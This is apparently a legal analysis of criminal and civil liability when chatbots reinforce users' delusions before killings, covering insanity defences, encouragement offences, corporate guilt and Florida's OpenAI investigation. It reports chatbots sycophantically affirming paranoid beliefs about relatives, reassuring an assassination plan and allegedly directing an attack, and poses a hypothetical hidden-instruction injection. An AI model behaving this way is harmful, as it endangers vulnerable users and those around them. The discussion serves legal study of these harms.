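In England, a deluded killer who fails the M'Naghten test can still avoid a murder conviction by proving diminished responsibility under section 2 of the *Homicide Act 1957*, as amended in 2009. The defence applies only to murder, so it could not have helped Keal, whose victims survived. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, but for manslaughter the judge can choose anything from a hospital order to life imprisonment.

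The defendant has to show an "abnormality of mental functioning", which means a state of mind that ordinary people would call abnormal. It must have arisen from a "recognised medical condition" and must have substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or exercise self-control. Any one of the three is enough. The UK Supreme Court held in *R v Golds* (2016) that an impairment is not substantial merely because it is more than trivial. The abnormality must also have caused the killing or contributed significantly to it. The CPS, the public prosecutor in England and Wales, notes that the defendant has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities and will probably need an expert.

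"AI-associated psychosis" is not a diagnosis, so it would not count as a recognised medical condition. But the user may have a condition that is recognised, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, delusional disorder, severe depression with psychosis, or a brief psychotic episode with no history of illness. Nathan and Medland, in *Psychiatric expert evidence and the new partial defences of diminished responsibility*, explain that the amended law requires an accepted diagnosis but no longer limits the defence to certain kinds of cause. A doctor can therefore diagnose delusional disorder without deciding whether a chatbot brought it on.

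An accepted diagnosis does not guarantee a defence of diminished responsibility. The defendant in *R v Dowds* claimed the defence because he had been drunk, and pointed out that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes acute intoxication. The court held that a recognised condition is necessary but not always sufficient, and that voluntary drunkenness does not support the defence.

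The rule is hardest on a user with no diagnosable illness. Suppose a lonely man with no psychiatric history talks to a flattering chatbot for months and comes to believe that his sister is plotting against him. If psychiatrists conclude that he was gullible but well, he cannot rely on a defence of insanity or diminished responsibility. Yet the chatbot may have contributed more to his belief than it would to the delusions of someone with long-standing schizophrenia.

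The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) proposes changing the name of the verdict in English law. Someone who intended to kill but proves diminished responsibility would be guilty of "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter, and the judge would still choose the sentence, up to life. The Law Commission (2026) would not allow partial defences to a new offence of second-degree murder, which would cover killers who intended serious injury but not death. The Commission plans to consult on the defences themselves in summer 2027 and publish its final report in 2028.

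### A man who thinks his aunt is poisoning him

In a hypothetical case, a man named Tom has a psychotic disorder and lives with his aunt. For weeks he has told a chatbot that his food tastes strange, and it has agreed that his aunt is poisoning him. One night he wakes to find her standing over his bed with a glass of water. He believes she is about to force a fatal dose into his mouth, and he kills her.

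Tom knows he is killing a person, so he understands the nature of his act. But he thinks he is defending himself against a murderer, which is lawful and which most people think is right. An English jury could therefore find that he did not know he was doing wrong. The old rule on partial delusions would also help him, because he would have had a good claim of self-defence if the facts had been as he believed. In a Model Penal Code state, he could argue that he lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that the killing was wrongful. In Kansas, he has no insanity defence, because he meant to kill a human being.

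Now suppose he believes she is only spying on him, through a camera hidden in the glass. As before, the chatbot agrees with him and he kills her.

| Test | He believes she is about to poison him | He believes she is spying on him |
|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten: did not know the nature of the act | Fails | Fails |
| M'Naghten: did not know it was wrong, as in *Keal* | Probably succeeds | Probably fails |
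| M'Naghten: delusion treated as true | Probably succeeds | Fails |
| Model Penal Code | Probably succeeds | Uncertain |
| Kansas | Fails | Fails |
| Diminished responsibility | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |

The English insanity defence weakens most if Tom imagines a camera rather than poison, because nobody may kill a relative for spying and he probably knows that. He might still succeed if his thinking was so disordered that he could not reason about right and wrong at all. Under the Model Penal Code, he could argue that his illness had taken away his self-control. Diminished responsibility hardly changes, because his ability to form a rational judgement is equally impaired in both cases.

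The same illness could lead to an acquittal or a murder conviction depending on what the man imagined, which seems odd. The best defence of the distinction is that a person who knows he is not allowed to kill still has a reason to stop, even if he is very ill. Timing matters for the same reason. If Tom waits until the next afternoon and kills his aunt while she is watching television, he has had time to leave or call the police, and his claim of self-defence is much weaker. Soelberg's published chats do not show whether he thought he was in immediate danger when he killed his mother.

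### Where the delusion came from

The results in the table would be the same if Tom had got the idea from a neighbour or a voice in his head. The jury has to decide what he understood and how far his illness impaired him, not who gave him the idea. Windle's lawyers offered an explanation of where his alleged insanity had come from, but the court applied the ordinary test regardless of the nature of his condition.

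The source of a disorder does matter in automatism, a defence for someone who had no control over his body. LawTeacher's *Insanity, Automatism and Intoxication Lecture* describes a defendant whose defence was automatism rather than insanity because the court treated the insulin he had taken as an external cause. Automatism can lead to a full acquittal, with no power to send the person to hospital. It is a poor fit for killings like Tom's because, although a chatbot's words also come from outside the user, a man who is persuaded to pick up a knife still chooses to use it.

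So the user's acquittal or conviction does not settle whether the company was at fault. Similarly, under Section 2, one person's diminished responsibility does not prevent another person involved in the killing from being guilty of murder. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, English courts can also convict someone who deliberately uses an insane person to commit a crime, but only if whoever planned the crime had a guilty mind.

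The chatbot's replies may still be important evidence of what the defendant believed and when. In Keal's case, psychiatrists had to infer this partly from his apologies during the attack. One of them, Dr Sandford, doubted that the belief was a fixed delusion because Keal seemed able to reconsider it when his father begged him to stop. Chat logs could show whether a user reconsidered his belief when given evidence against it. But if the chatbot always agreed with him, the logs may show a steady belief without showing whether evidence could have changed it.

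### Drink, drugs and long hours online

The principle that the source of a delusion does not matter has one large exception. A defendant who loses touch with reality because he chose to drink or take drugs usually has no defence. *Wood, Regina v (No 1)* explains that, as a matter of public policy, the law does not normally excuse someone for doing drunk what he might not have done sober. Drunkenness can still show that he never formed the intention required for a crime such as murder.

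The rule extends to mistakes. Under English law a man who honestly but wrongly thinks someone is attacking him may have a claim of self-defence, but according to CPS guidance he has none if he made the mistake because he was drunk. *Blaming the intoxicated mind* (Crombag, 2020) discusses a harsher example, *R v Taj*, in which Taj attacked a harmless man he had mistaken for a terrorist. Taj was apparently sober by then, but the court attributed his delusion to earlier drinking and drug-taking and upheld his conviction.

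A psychotic defendant who had not taken drink or drugs faces a different limit on self-defence. In *SO v The Crown*, the defendant struggled with police officers he believed were agents of evil spirits. The court held that he could not use his insane beliefs to set the standard for reasonable force, and gave him an insanity verdict instead of an outright acquittal. Tom would probably get the same answer if he claimed ordinary self-defence.

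If courts treated heavy chatbot use like drinking, prosecutors could argue that the user had brought the delusion on himself and should lose his defence, as Taj did. That would be hard to justify because, unlike drinkers, few chatbot users know the risk. A chatbot is also not a substance, and extending the rule to chatbots would raise awkward questions about whether it should also cover books, religious groups and online forums.

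The user's lawyers might prefer to compare him to someone whose drink was spiked, since he wanted conversation and did not choose the delusion, but this would gain him little. In England it would not excuse him if he still meant to kill, because the House of Lords ruled in 1994 that a man who had been drugged by someone else was guilty if he formed the necessary intention. The Model Penal Code allows a defence of involuntary intoxication, but the defendant has to show the same lack of capacity as for insanity.

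Long-term use has a closer parallel in alcohol dependence, which English courts accept can be a recognised medical condition. *R v Stewart* says a diagnosis requires at least three of six signs together during the previous year: craving, difficulty controlling use, physical withdrawal, tolerance, neglect of other interests and continued use despite harm. Someone who uses ChatGPT for 14 hours a day might show several of these. No official diagnosis of chatbot dependence exists, although the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder. Even if doctors created one, dependence would better explain why a man kept talking to the chatbot than why he killed someone.

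*Methamphetamine-Associated Psychosis and Criminal Responsibility* (2025) reports that most US states accept a drug-related psychosis that outlasts the drug as a possible basis for a defence, though a passing psychosis during intoxication may not be enough. Connecticut is stricter and excludes a mental disease that the defendant caused by voluntarily drinking or taking unprescribed drugs. Soelberg's alcoholism could therefore have become a central issue if he had lived to stand trial.

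The effects of drugs and chatbots can also be hard to separate. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors diagnosed mania caused by a substance. If a patient like him killed someone, an English jury might have to decide how much of his psychosis came from the drug. A jury made a similar judgement in a case reported by ICLR (2017), in which a man with schizophrenia stabbed someone to death during a three-day binge. He blamed the schizophrenia, but a prosecution expert blamed the drink and drugs, and the jury convicted him of murder.

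### Insanity pleas in practice

Whittemore's case is the clearest known example of a successful insanity defence by a killer who had been using a chatbot heavily. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that police found him walking naked along the road after the attack. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Maine's test is whether a mental disease left the defendant without substantial capacity to appreciate that his conduct was wrong. The psychologists for the state and the defence both thought Whittemore met it. Their agreement put him in a much stronger position than Keal.

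The state's psychologist said that his use of ChatGPT and stress at work had helped make him unstable. That may explain why he became ill when he did, but the defence depended on how ill he was. There is no sign that it would have failed if he had not used ChatGPT. Chail pleaded guilty, so his case did not test the defence in England.

Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, studied 29 Quebec decisions about people with delusions involving AI or related technology. Twenty of the 29 had been violent towards others. Violence was more common where AI was central to the delusion (12 of 15) than where it was not (8 of 14), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The delusions were about AI, but the study does not show that chatbots encouraged them. It also covers only cases in which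 a court or tribunal had discussed danger, confinement or treatment, so it cannot show how often such delusions lead to violence.

Insanity defences are rare and usually fail. The best-known American figures date from 1991, when Lisa Callahan and colleagues found that defendants in eight states pleaded insanity in about 1 per cent of felony cases and succeeded in about a quarter of those. In 2013, the Law Commission put the number of insanity verdicts in England and Wales at about 30 a year.

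Some jurors resist the insanity defence even when they have doubts about the defendant's sanity. Lindsay Clancy, who killed her three children in Massachusetts, stood trial in 2026 in a case that did not involve chatbots. A defence psychologist testified that she had not appreciated the "wrongfulness" of the killings (AP, *Psychologist testifies Lindsay Clancy was not criminally responsible*, 2026). The trial ended without a verdict because one juror would not agree to acquit her. Other jurors said he had admitted doubts about the prosecution's case but could not get past what she had done to her children (Levenson, *Lindsay Clancy's holdout juror shows ongoing skepticism of the 'insanity defense'*, 2026).

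Defendants whose insanity plea succeeds usually don't go free. Maine law (*MRS Title 15, §103*) requires the court to commit them to an institution for care and treatment, and Whittemore will stay in hospital until a judge accepts that he is no longer dangerous. In Canada, according to research that Hudon and Pagé cite, people found not criminally responsible stay under supervision longer than people convicted of crimes. This gives a defendant some reason not to fake insanity, although the incentive to fake it is much stronger if he is facing life in prison.

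Chatbots could make it easier to fake mental illness. For *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 fifteen questions about mental illness, the insanity defence and feigned symptoms, five times each. Three forensic psychiatrists rated 80 per cent of the answers accurate, 14 per cent partly accurate and 6 per cent inaccurate. The chatbot correctly answered, for example, that people who hear voices giving orders often say they do not have to obey all of them, which someone who is faking might not know.

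The model was much worse at playing a whole patient. Asked to imitate disordered speech, it had the patient explain that "sometimes the words trip over each other, like dancers with too many partners". Someone with real thought disorder would be more likely to speak in a muddled way than to describe it so neatly. The researchers ran the test in February 2024 on a model that is now several generations old, so psychiatrists today can take little reassurance from the result.

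A defendant's earlier conversations with a chatbot may be better evidence of a delusion than symptoms he describes after his arrest. If he told the chatbot months before the killing that he feared being poisoned, and his family noticed the same fear, he is less likely to have invented it for his trial. But someone planning a murder could also write such messages in advance, so psychiatrists would still have to check them against his behavior at the time.

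## The view that the chatbot or its maker is guilty of encouraging the crime

Many people who read these conversations think that a human who wrote the chatbot's half would face prison. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took this view in April 2026, when he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

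The comparison with a human friend works better for some cases than for others. If a friend had known that Chail meant to kill the Queen and told him it would be all right to go early, the police would probably have investigated that friend. They would probably also have investigated anyone who sent Gavalas to the airport to kill a driver, as Gemini allegedly did. Soelberg's published chats are harder to judge this way. A friend who agreed that his mother was poisoning him would have done great harm, but agreeing with an accusation is not the same as asking for a killing, and people who feed a friend's grievances rarely end up in court.

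### What makes a human encourager guilty

England abolished its old offence of incitement in 2008 and replaced it with three offences in sections 44 to 46 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. All three require an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime. Under section 44, the person must also intend to encourage or assist it, and being able to foresee that effect is not enough. Section 45 covers someone who believes that the crime will happen and that his act will encourage or assist it, even if he would rather it did not happen. Section 46 covers someone who believes that at least one of several crimes will happen but does not know which, such as a man who lends a gun to a gang that might use it for robbery or murder.

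A person can be guilty of encouraging a crime that never takes place, and encouraging a murder carries up to life imprisonment even if nobody dies. A defendant has a defence if he proves that he acted reasonably. *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013), a report by the Commons Justice Committee, calls the offences "tortuous", a word it takes from the Court of Appeal.

A killer's mental illness is no defence for someone who encouraged him. If someone urges a psychotic man to kill, section 47 lets prosecutors rely on the encourager's own guilty state of mind, whether or not the psychotic man had one.

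American law uses different categories for the same conduct. Solicitation is asking or encouraging somebody to commit a particular crime, and the speaker is guilty even if the listener refuses. Complicity is criminal liability for helping or encouraging a crime that another person then commits. Under the Model Penal Code, both require the defendant to *want* the crime to happen. New York is unusual in also having a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for helping someone while believing he probably intends to commit a crime.

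In a 1967 California case, Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that he was not criminally liable, because he charged them the same as everyone else and had no stake in their business. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) uses the case to explain why a developer that merely knows some users are dangerous is probably not an accomplice. Someone in Lauria's position would be at greater risk of liability under section 45 of the English Act, because believing that a crime will be committed can be enough.

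The US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, imposes another limit. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about taking revenge on the government. The court held that a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker means to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Four years later it applied this test strictly and threw out the conviction of a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later".

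*Brandenburg* protects advocacy, but it gives much less protection to private requests for a specific crime. The Supreme Court has repeatedly treated solicitation as unprotected, most recently in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). A man who told Soelberg to kill his mother could not have used free speech as a defense, though he might have if he had said only that traitors in general deserve to die.

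### Words that amounted to manslaughter

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for what she had said to her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, while he was miles away. Roy, 18, killed himself in his truck in July 2014, when Carter was 17. She had been urging him to do it in text messages. When he became frightened and got out of the truck, she told him over the phone to get back in, and then did not get help. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her free-speech argument.

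For this kind of manslaughter, it was enough that Carter recklessly ignored an obvious and serious danger to Roy. She did not have to want him to die. The court also rejected the argument that Roy freely chose to die, finding that he had changed his mind and she had overcome his will.

The trial judge convicted Carter for telling Roy to get back in the truck and then failing to get help. He did not convict her for her earlier texts, because he found that Roy had broken the chain of events by getting out. This makes *Carter* a poor precedent for prosecuting someone over weeks of flattering messages. It would fit a case in which a user hesitated at the last moment and the chatbot told him to carry on, but nothing in Soelberg's public chats resembles that. Roy was also both the listener and the victim. If a listener kills someone else, a prosecutor would ordinarily treat the speaker as an accomplice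 and have to prove that the speaker wanted the killing. English prosecutors would probably have charged Carter with encouraging suicide, which is a separate offence.

### The same words from a chatbot

Text can encourage a crime whether a person or a chatbot writes it. When Chail asked three days before Christmas whether he could act sooner, Sarai's reassurance could encourage him as much as the same words from a friend. Gemini's alleged directions to the airport would easily count as assistance. Saying "I believe you" to a man who thinks his mother is drugging him is a borderline case. It could encourage violence if he was already thinking about revenge, but the published exchanges do not show that he was.

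A case against the chatbot fails on the question of intention. When Sheppard asked ChatGPT about this, it replied that it forms no goals and only simulates helping. That answer is weak evidence, because a model's training shapes how it describes itself. Sarai's inconsistency is better evidence. An accomplice who wanted the Queen dead would not have kept telling the assassin to stay alive. The replies are better explained as agreement with whatever he had just written.

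Knowledge is harder to dismiss. A current model can usually work out from a conversation what the user is planning, and would probably answer correctly if given the transcript and asked. Philosophers dispute whether that amounts to belief, but it would be odd to deny that the model had the information. In the Florida case it had a good deal. Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, asked how many victims it takes to get media attention and how Florida punishes school shooters, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Soelberg gave ChatGPT much less indication that he would commit a crime. Section 45 requires a belief that the crime *will* happen, and a person could read all his published messages without forming that belief.

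*Brandenburg*'s imminence test would also cause problems if a court treated the replies as advocacy. The chatbot reassured Chail three days before he reached Windsor, and Gavalas went to Miami days before he died and found no truck to attack. WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) reported that Ikner's last question, shortly before the shooting, was about his shotgun's safety mechanism. That is close enough in time, but an answer about a safety catch is practical help, which *Brandenburg* was not designed to deal with.

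Even a chatbot that met all these conditions could not be a defendant. The English offences apply to "a person", which in English statutes normally includes companies and other organisations but has never included software. American criminal law does not cover software either.

### Whether a chatbot can deserve blame

Legislatures could close that gap, as they did for companies, and some people think they should. The best argument compares chatbots to companies. A company has no feelings, yet most people are comfortable blaming one, because it pursues aims, acts on information and can change course when given a reason. The philosopher Christian List has argued that AI systems could be agents in this sense too. A chatbot adjusts its replies to what the user says and, unlike a dog, can explain why killing one's mother is wrong if asked. So when it tells a frightened man that his mother is protecting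 a surveillance device, it seems to fall short of a standard it can describe.

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system could meet the ordinary requirements for a crime, including the mental ones. Sheppard accepts that software has no guilty mind, but makes a narrower proposal that would let prosecutors rely on a "functional equivalent" where a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still produces replies that clearly help. She leaves open whom the state would punish and how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) doubts that courts will ever accept that an AI has intent of any kind.

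The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. A company can be held to account because it keeps its aims and records from one year to the next, but it is much less clear what one would be blaming in Soelberg's case. The model was also used by millions of other people, most of whom got harmless answers, and "Bobby", the character he confided in, was partly his own invention. OpenAI can also replace a model long before a court reaches a verdict on it. The comparison may become stronger for AI agents that pursue a single goal over months, but ChatGPT in 2025 mostly responded to the user's latest message.

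A chatbot would also be hard to punish, because it has no liberty to lose and no money to pay a fine. Engineers could delete or retrain it, but they already do that with faulty software. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch have pointed out that one familiar objection to punishing without fault, that it unfairly labels people as wrongdoers, does not apply to an AI. That seems right, but it also suggests that convicting the AI would achieve little, because a penalty that cannot be unfair to anybody probably does not hurt anybody either.

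Critics also worry that blaming the chatbot would let the company escape responsibility. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline tried to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline liable, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability.

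California has now ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

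The law still lets a company present evidence that its software did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI could therefore argue that Soelberg's illness and his own decisions caused his mother's death. The two sides may also have to argue about whether the law applies to their case, because Adams died and her estate sued before it took effect. Prosecutors cannot use the law, since it covers only civil claims.

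The worry that blaming chatbots would shield companies is a good reason for laws like this one, but it does not prove that chatbots are blameless. When an employee commits fraud at work, a court can punish both the employee and the firm. A legislature that recognised chatbots as wrongdoers could likewise keep the company liable, though it would then be fair to ask what convicting the chatbot added.

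### Using an insane person to commit a crime

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who gets a child or an insane person to commit a crime is guilty as the principal, as if he had done it himself. In an English case from 1840, Catherine Michael gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, but her young son gave it to the baby, who died. Neither the nurse nor the boy had committed a crime. Michael was guilty of murder because she had meant the baby to die.

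Suppose that Tom, who thinks his aunt is poisoning him, has a cousin who stands to inherit from her. The cousin gets into Tom's account and adds hidden instructions telling the chatbot to confirm that the aunt is a murderer who will strike that night. Tom kills her, and a jury finds him insane. The cousin is guilty of murder. Neither Tom's insanity nor the chatbot's lack of a mind would excuse the cousin, who used both Tom and the chatbot as instruments. Hallevy applies the same reasoning to a programmer who deliberately builds a system to commit crimes.

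Without the cousin, only Tom wants the aunt dead. The chatbot's replies might be unchanged and just as harmful, but the doctrine of innocent agency requires a person with a guilty mind behind them. Nobody has alleged that anyone at OpenAI or Google wanted Adams or a truck driver to die.

The doctrine also applies only if the user is innocent in law. Many deluded killers fail the English insanity test, and one who successfully pleads diminished responsibility is still guilty of manslaughter. Anyone who had persuaded such a killer to act would face charges as an accomplice, which require much the same proof of intention.

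The Model Penal Code may reach a little further. It covers anyone who, with the state of mind a crime requires, causes an "irresponsible person" to commit it. For manslaughter, that state of mind is recklessness, so a prosecutor could try to argue that a developer recklessly caused a psychotic user to kill. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the killing and that someone at the company was reckless.

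### Whether the company can have a guilty mind

Since a company cannot think, the law has to attribute to it the state of mind of someone who works there. Under American federal law, this can be even a fairly junior employee. The Supreme Court held in 1909, in a case about illegal railway rebates, that a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some states require the involvement of a senior manager.

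Just Security suggests that courts may one day have to ask whether an AI was acting within the scope of its "employment". For now, that approach can't make a company guilty of a crime that requires intent, because a chatbot has no guilty intention to attribute to the company. Prosecutors have to find a human who had that intention, and past cases, most of which Just Security discusses, show what they need to prove.

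| Case | What the defendant allegedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backpage, classified advertising site | Staff edited prostitution adverts and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators | Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more |
| FedEx | Kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings | Prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial |
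| Ford | Executives knew that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and put cost first | A jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide |
| Uber | Its self-driving car killed a pedestrian | Prosecutors charged the backup driver and found no basis for charging the company |
| Marjorie Knoller, dog owner | Ignored warnings and about 30 incidents before her dogs killed a neighbour | A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the conviction eventually stood |

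For crimes that require intention, OpenAI looks much more like FedEx than like Backpage. It offers a general service to everyone, and no one has produced evidence that it built features to attract killers. The Justice Department has said it does not want to prosecute such companies. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should not generally be held responsible when other people misuse them. He was talking about cryptocurrency, but added that the law is the same for every technology. But ChatGPT is not quite as neutral as a parcel service, because it has told users that their suspicions were correct.

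A cleverer argument is that a developer with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that a few of them will commit violent crimes after its chatbot has encouraged them, even though it does not know which ones. Section 46 of the English Act, which requires a belief that one or more of several crimes will happen, seems at first to cover this. Ashton, a scholar cited in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, has proposed relying on developers' "oblique" intent. A person obliquely intends a result if they do not want it but know it is virtually certain, as when a man blows up a plane to claim the insurance on its cargo, knowing the passengers will die.

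The argument is too broad because it would also apply to car makers, who are equally certain that some buyers will kill people with their cars, and to phone companies, which know that criminals will use their networks. A developer knows only that something terrible will probably happen somewhere, through a service that most people use harmlessly, whereas the man with the bomb knows that the passengers on that particular plane will die. In England the defence of acting reasonably would probably protect the developer. The developer would lose that protection if it knew about a specific danger and could easily have removed the danger, but recklessness would then be a more accurate charge than encouraging crime.

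Recklessness is the more realistic accusation. It means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it doesn't require wanting the harm. The Knoller case offers a comparison because a dog, like a chatbot, cannot commit murder. A jury still convicted the owner of murder, after she had received repeated warnings about her two dogs. Courts then disagreed about how much danger she had to be aware of, but the conviction eventually stood. Just Security suggests that a developer might face similar liability if it repeatedly received credible warnings of specific, serious and imminent harm and decided against safeguards that were feasible and widely used.

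The law professor Matthew Tokson, quoted in The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), said that a convincing case against OpenAI would probably need internal documents showing that staff had recognised the risks and not taken them seriously enough. The Adams estate's allegation that Altman overrode safety objections is relevant, but an objection that testing was rushed is much less specific than a warning that psychotic users might attack their families. Ford's acquittal is also a caution, since prosecutors lost that case despite arguing that executives knew about a particular defect.

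Deliberate ignorance might not protect a company either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the guilt of people who help an AI agent commit a crime depend on whether they knew about the crime or were wilfully ignorant of it. An executive who told staff to stop reading reports about delusional users, so that nobody could say he knew, would be taking a similar risk.

English law makes it harder to attribute a guilty mind to a large company. The traditional rule counts only people who are the company's "directing mind and will", usually its directors. In 1971 the House of Lords applied this rule to the supermarket chain Tesco and held that the manager of one shop did not qualify. Parliament extended liability to the acts of senior managers in 2023, but only for economic crimes such as fraud. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed doing the same for other offences. Small companies are easier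 to convict under the traditional rule because the director may well have done everything himself.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 avoids the problem by not requiring proof that anyone had a guilty mind. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the dead person. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and senior management's failings must have been a substantial part of the breach. Jurors can consider whether attitudes and practices inside the organisation encouraged the failure. The usual penalty is a fine with no upper limit, and a court can also order the organisation to publicise its conviction.

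Corporate manslaughter is probably the English offence that best fits a chatbot company, because the accusation is mostly about how the company tested and supervised its product. The duty of care it requires can arise from supplying goods or services, but no court has decided whether a chatbot's developer owes a duty to a user's mother, who may never have used the product. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company caused the death, which depends on whether the user's act was free and informed enough to break the chain of causation. The offence covers only deaths from harm suffered in the UK, so it could not apply to the Adams case, or to the Chail case, where nobody died.

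### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is the first place where these arguments might reach a criminal court. Uthmeier's case rests on a state law that makes anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as guilty as the person who commits it. He said that if the bot were a person, it would be charged as a principal in first-degree murder, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. He did not mention intent, but Florida judges tell juries that a helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen. ChatGPT cannot meet that requirement, and no one has shown that its makers do.

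The investigators seem to be looking for evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. In their first subpoena, they demanded the company's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on when to contact the police. They also asked for lists of executives and of everyone working on ChatGPT. Uthmeier later said he wanted to know how much executives knew about what the chatbot was doing and what they had intended by its design. His office has added the killing of two University of South Florida students to the investigation, because the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

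OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave Ikner only public facts. Jill Schiefelbein, who teaches at the University of South Florida, made a similar point to the public broadcaster WUSF, saying she would not hold a car maker responsible when somebody uses its car to commit manslaughter. The comparison is reasonable when a chatbot gives facts about when a building is busy, but less convincing when it affirms delusions, because a car does not help persuade its driver that the victim is an enemy.

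Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free-speech law, expects Uthmeier to struggle. He is also concerned that if companies can commit a crime by failing to notice a dangerous user, they will have to monitor everyone's conversations and guess who might be planning something. Such monitoring matters particularly for people with psychosis, because some of them already believe that someone is watching them. Uthmeier has said that Ikner's questions should at least have prompted a report to the police.

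Tokson and the other legal experts the news agency AFP consulted for the article in The Star thought negligence or recklessness would be the most plausible charges, though these are often misdemeanours with light sentences. Even a minor conviction could damage the company's reputation. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, thought regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecution.

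In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would make it easier to prosecute companies. He said that a chatbot cannot be charged but the corporation that designed it can, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The law would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that participates in a crime, including those with practical control over its design, training or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida. The law might also apply to some social media companies, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

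His office did not publish a draft or say what a company would have to know or intend, so it is impossible to tell how far the proposal would change the law. If prosecutors still had to prove that executives were reckless, which is the hardest part of the case, the proposal would only add penalties. If they did not, a company could be guilty of a serious crime after taking every sensible precaution, and courts would probably examine the law closely under the First Amendment. Uthmeier also spoke of penalties for companies "when their chatbots break the law" (CBS News, *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*). A chatbot cannot break a law that requires intention, so the drafters would have to either invent a mental state for software, as Sheppard suggests, or list the kinds of reply that count as participating.

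A list of forbidden chatbot responses would be easiest to write for lucid criminals. It could ban advice on choosing a weapon or finding a crowd, which Ikner allegedly received. Soelberg's public chats contain no such advice. A ban on telling users that their relatives are plotting against them would be much harder to word, because the claim is sometimes true.

Florida's legislature is not due to consider any bill before its regular session in March 2027. The criminal investigation was still open in September 2026, when Uthmeier said he expected to issue more subpoenas. At the end of that month, WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) still described criminal charges as a possibility. The state's civil case against OpenAI and the victims' lawsuits over the shooting are continuing separately. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party'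 Crime* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the victims' lawsuits.

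## The view that the developer must pay: defective product and negligence

A plaintiff who sues OpenAI does not have to prove that anyone there had a guilty mind. If the claim is for a defective product, she does not even have to prove that anyone was careless. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule, called strict liability, in 1963, after a home woodworking tool threw a piece of wood at William Greenman's head. The court reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products because the people who get hurt can do little to protect themselves.

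Supporters of the suits against OpenAI reason similarly about Suzanne Adams. They argue that the company decided how ChatGPT would respond to her son and made money from it. Greenman could at least have inspected his tool before using it, whereas Adams, according to her estate, did not know that ChatGPT was describing her as a threat.

### What the Adams estate alleges

The estate's complaint is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The complaint's main allegations, as Collins and colleagues reported them, are that OpenAI deliberately made the model emotionally expressive and sycophantic, and instructed it not to challenge false premises and to stay engaged even when a conversation involved "imminent real-world harm". The estate also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google. The rushed testing matters much more to negligence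 and punitive damages than to the defective-product claim, because a chatbot that endorses delusions is just as dangerous however long its makers tested it.

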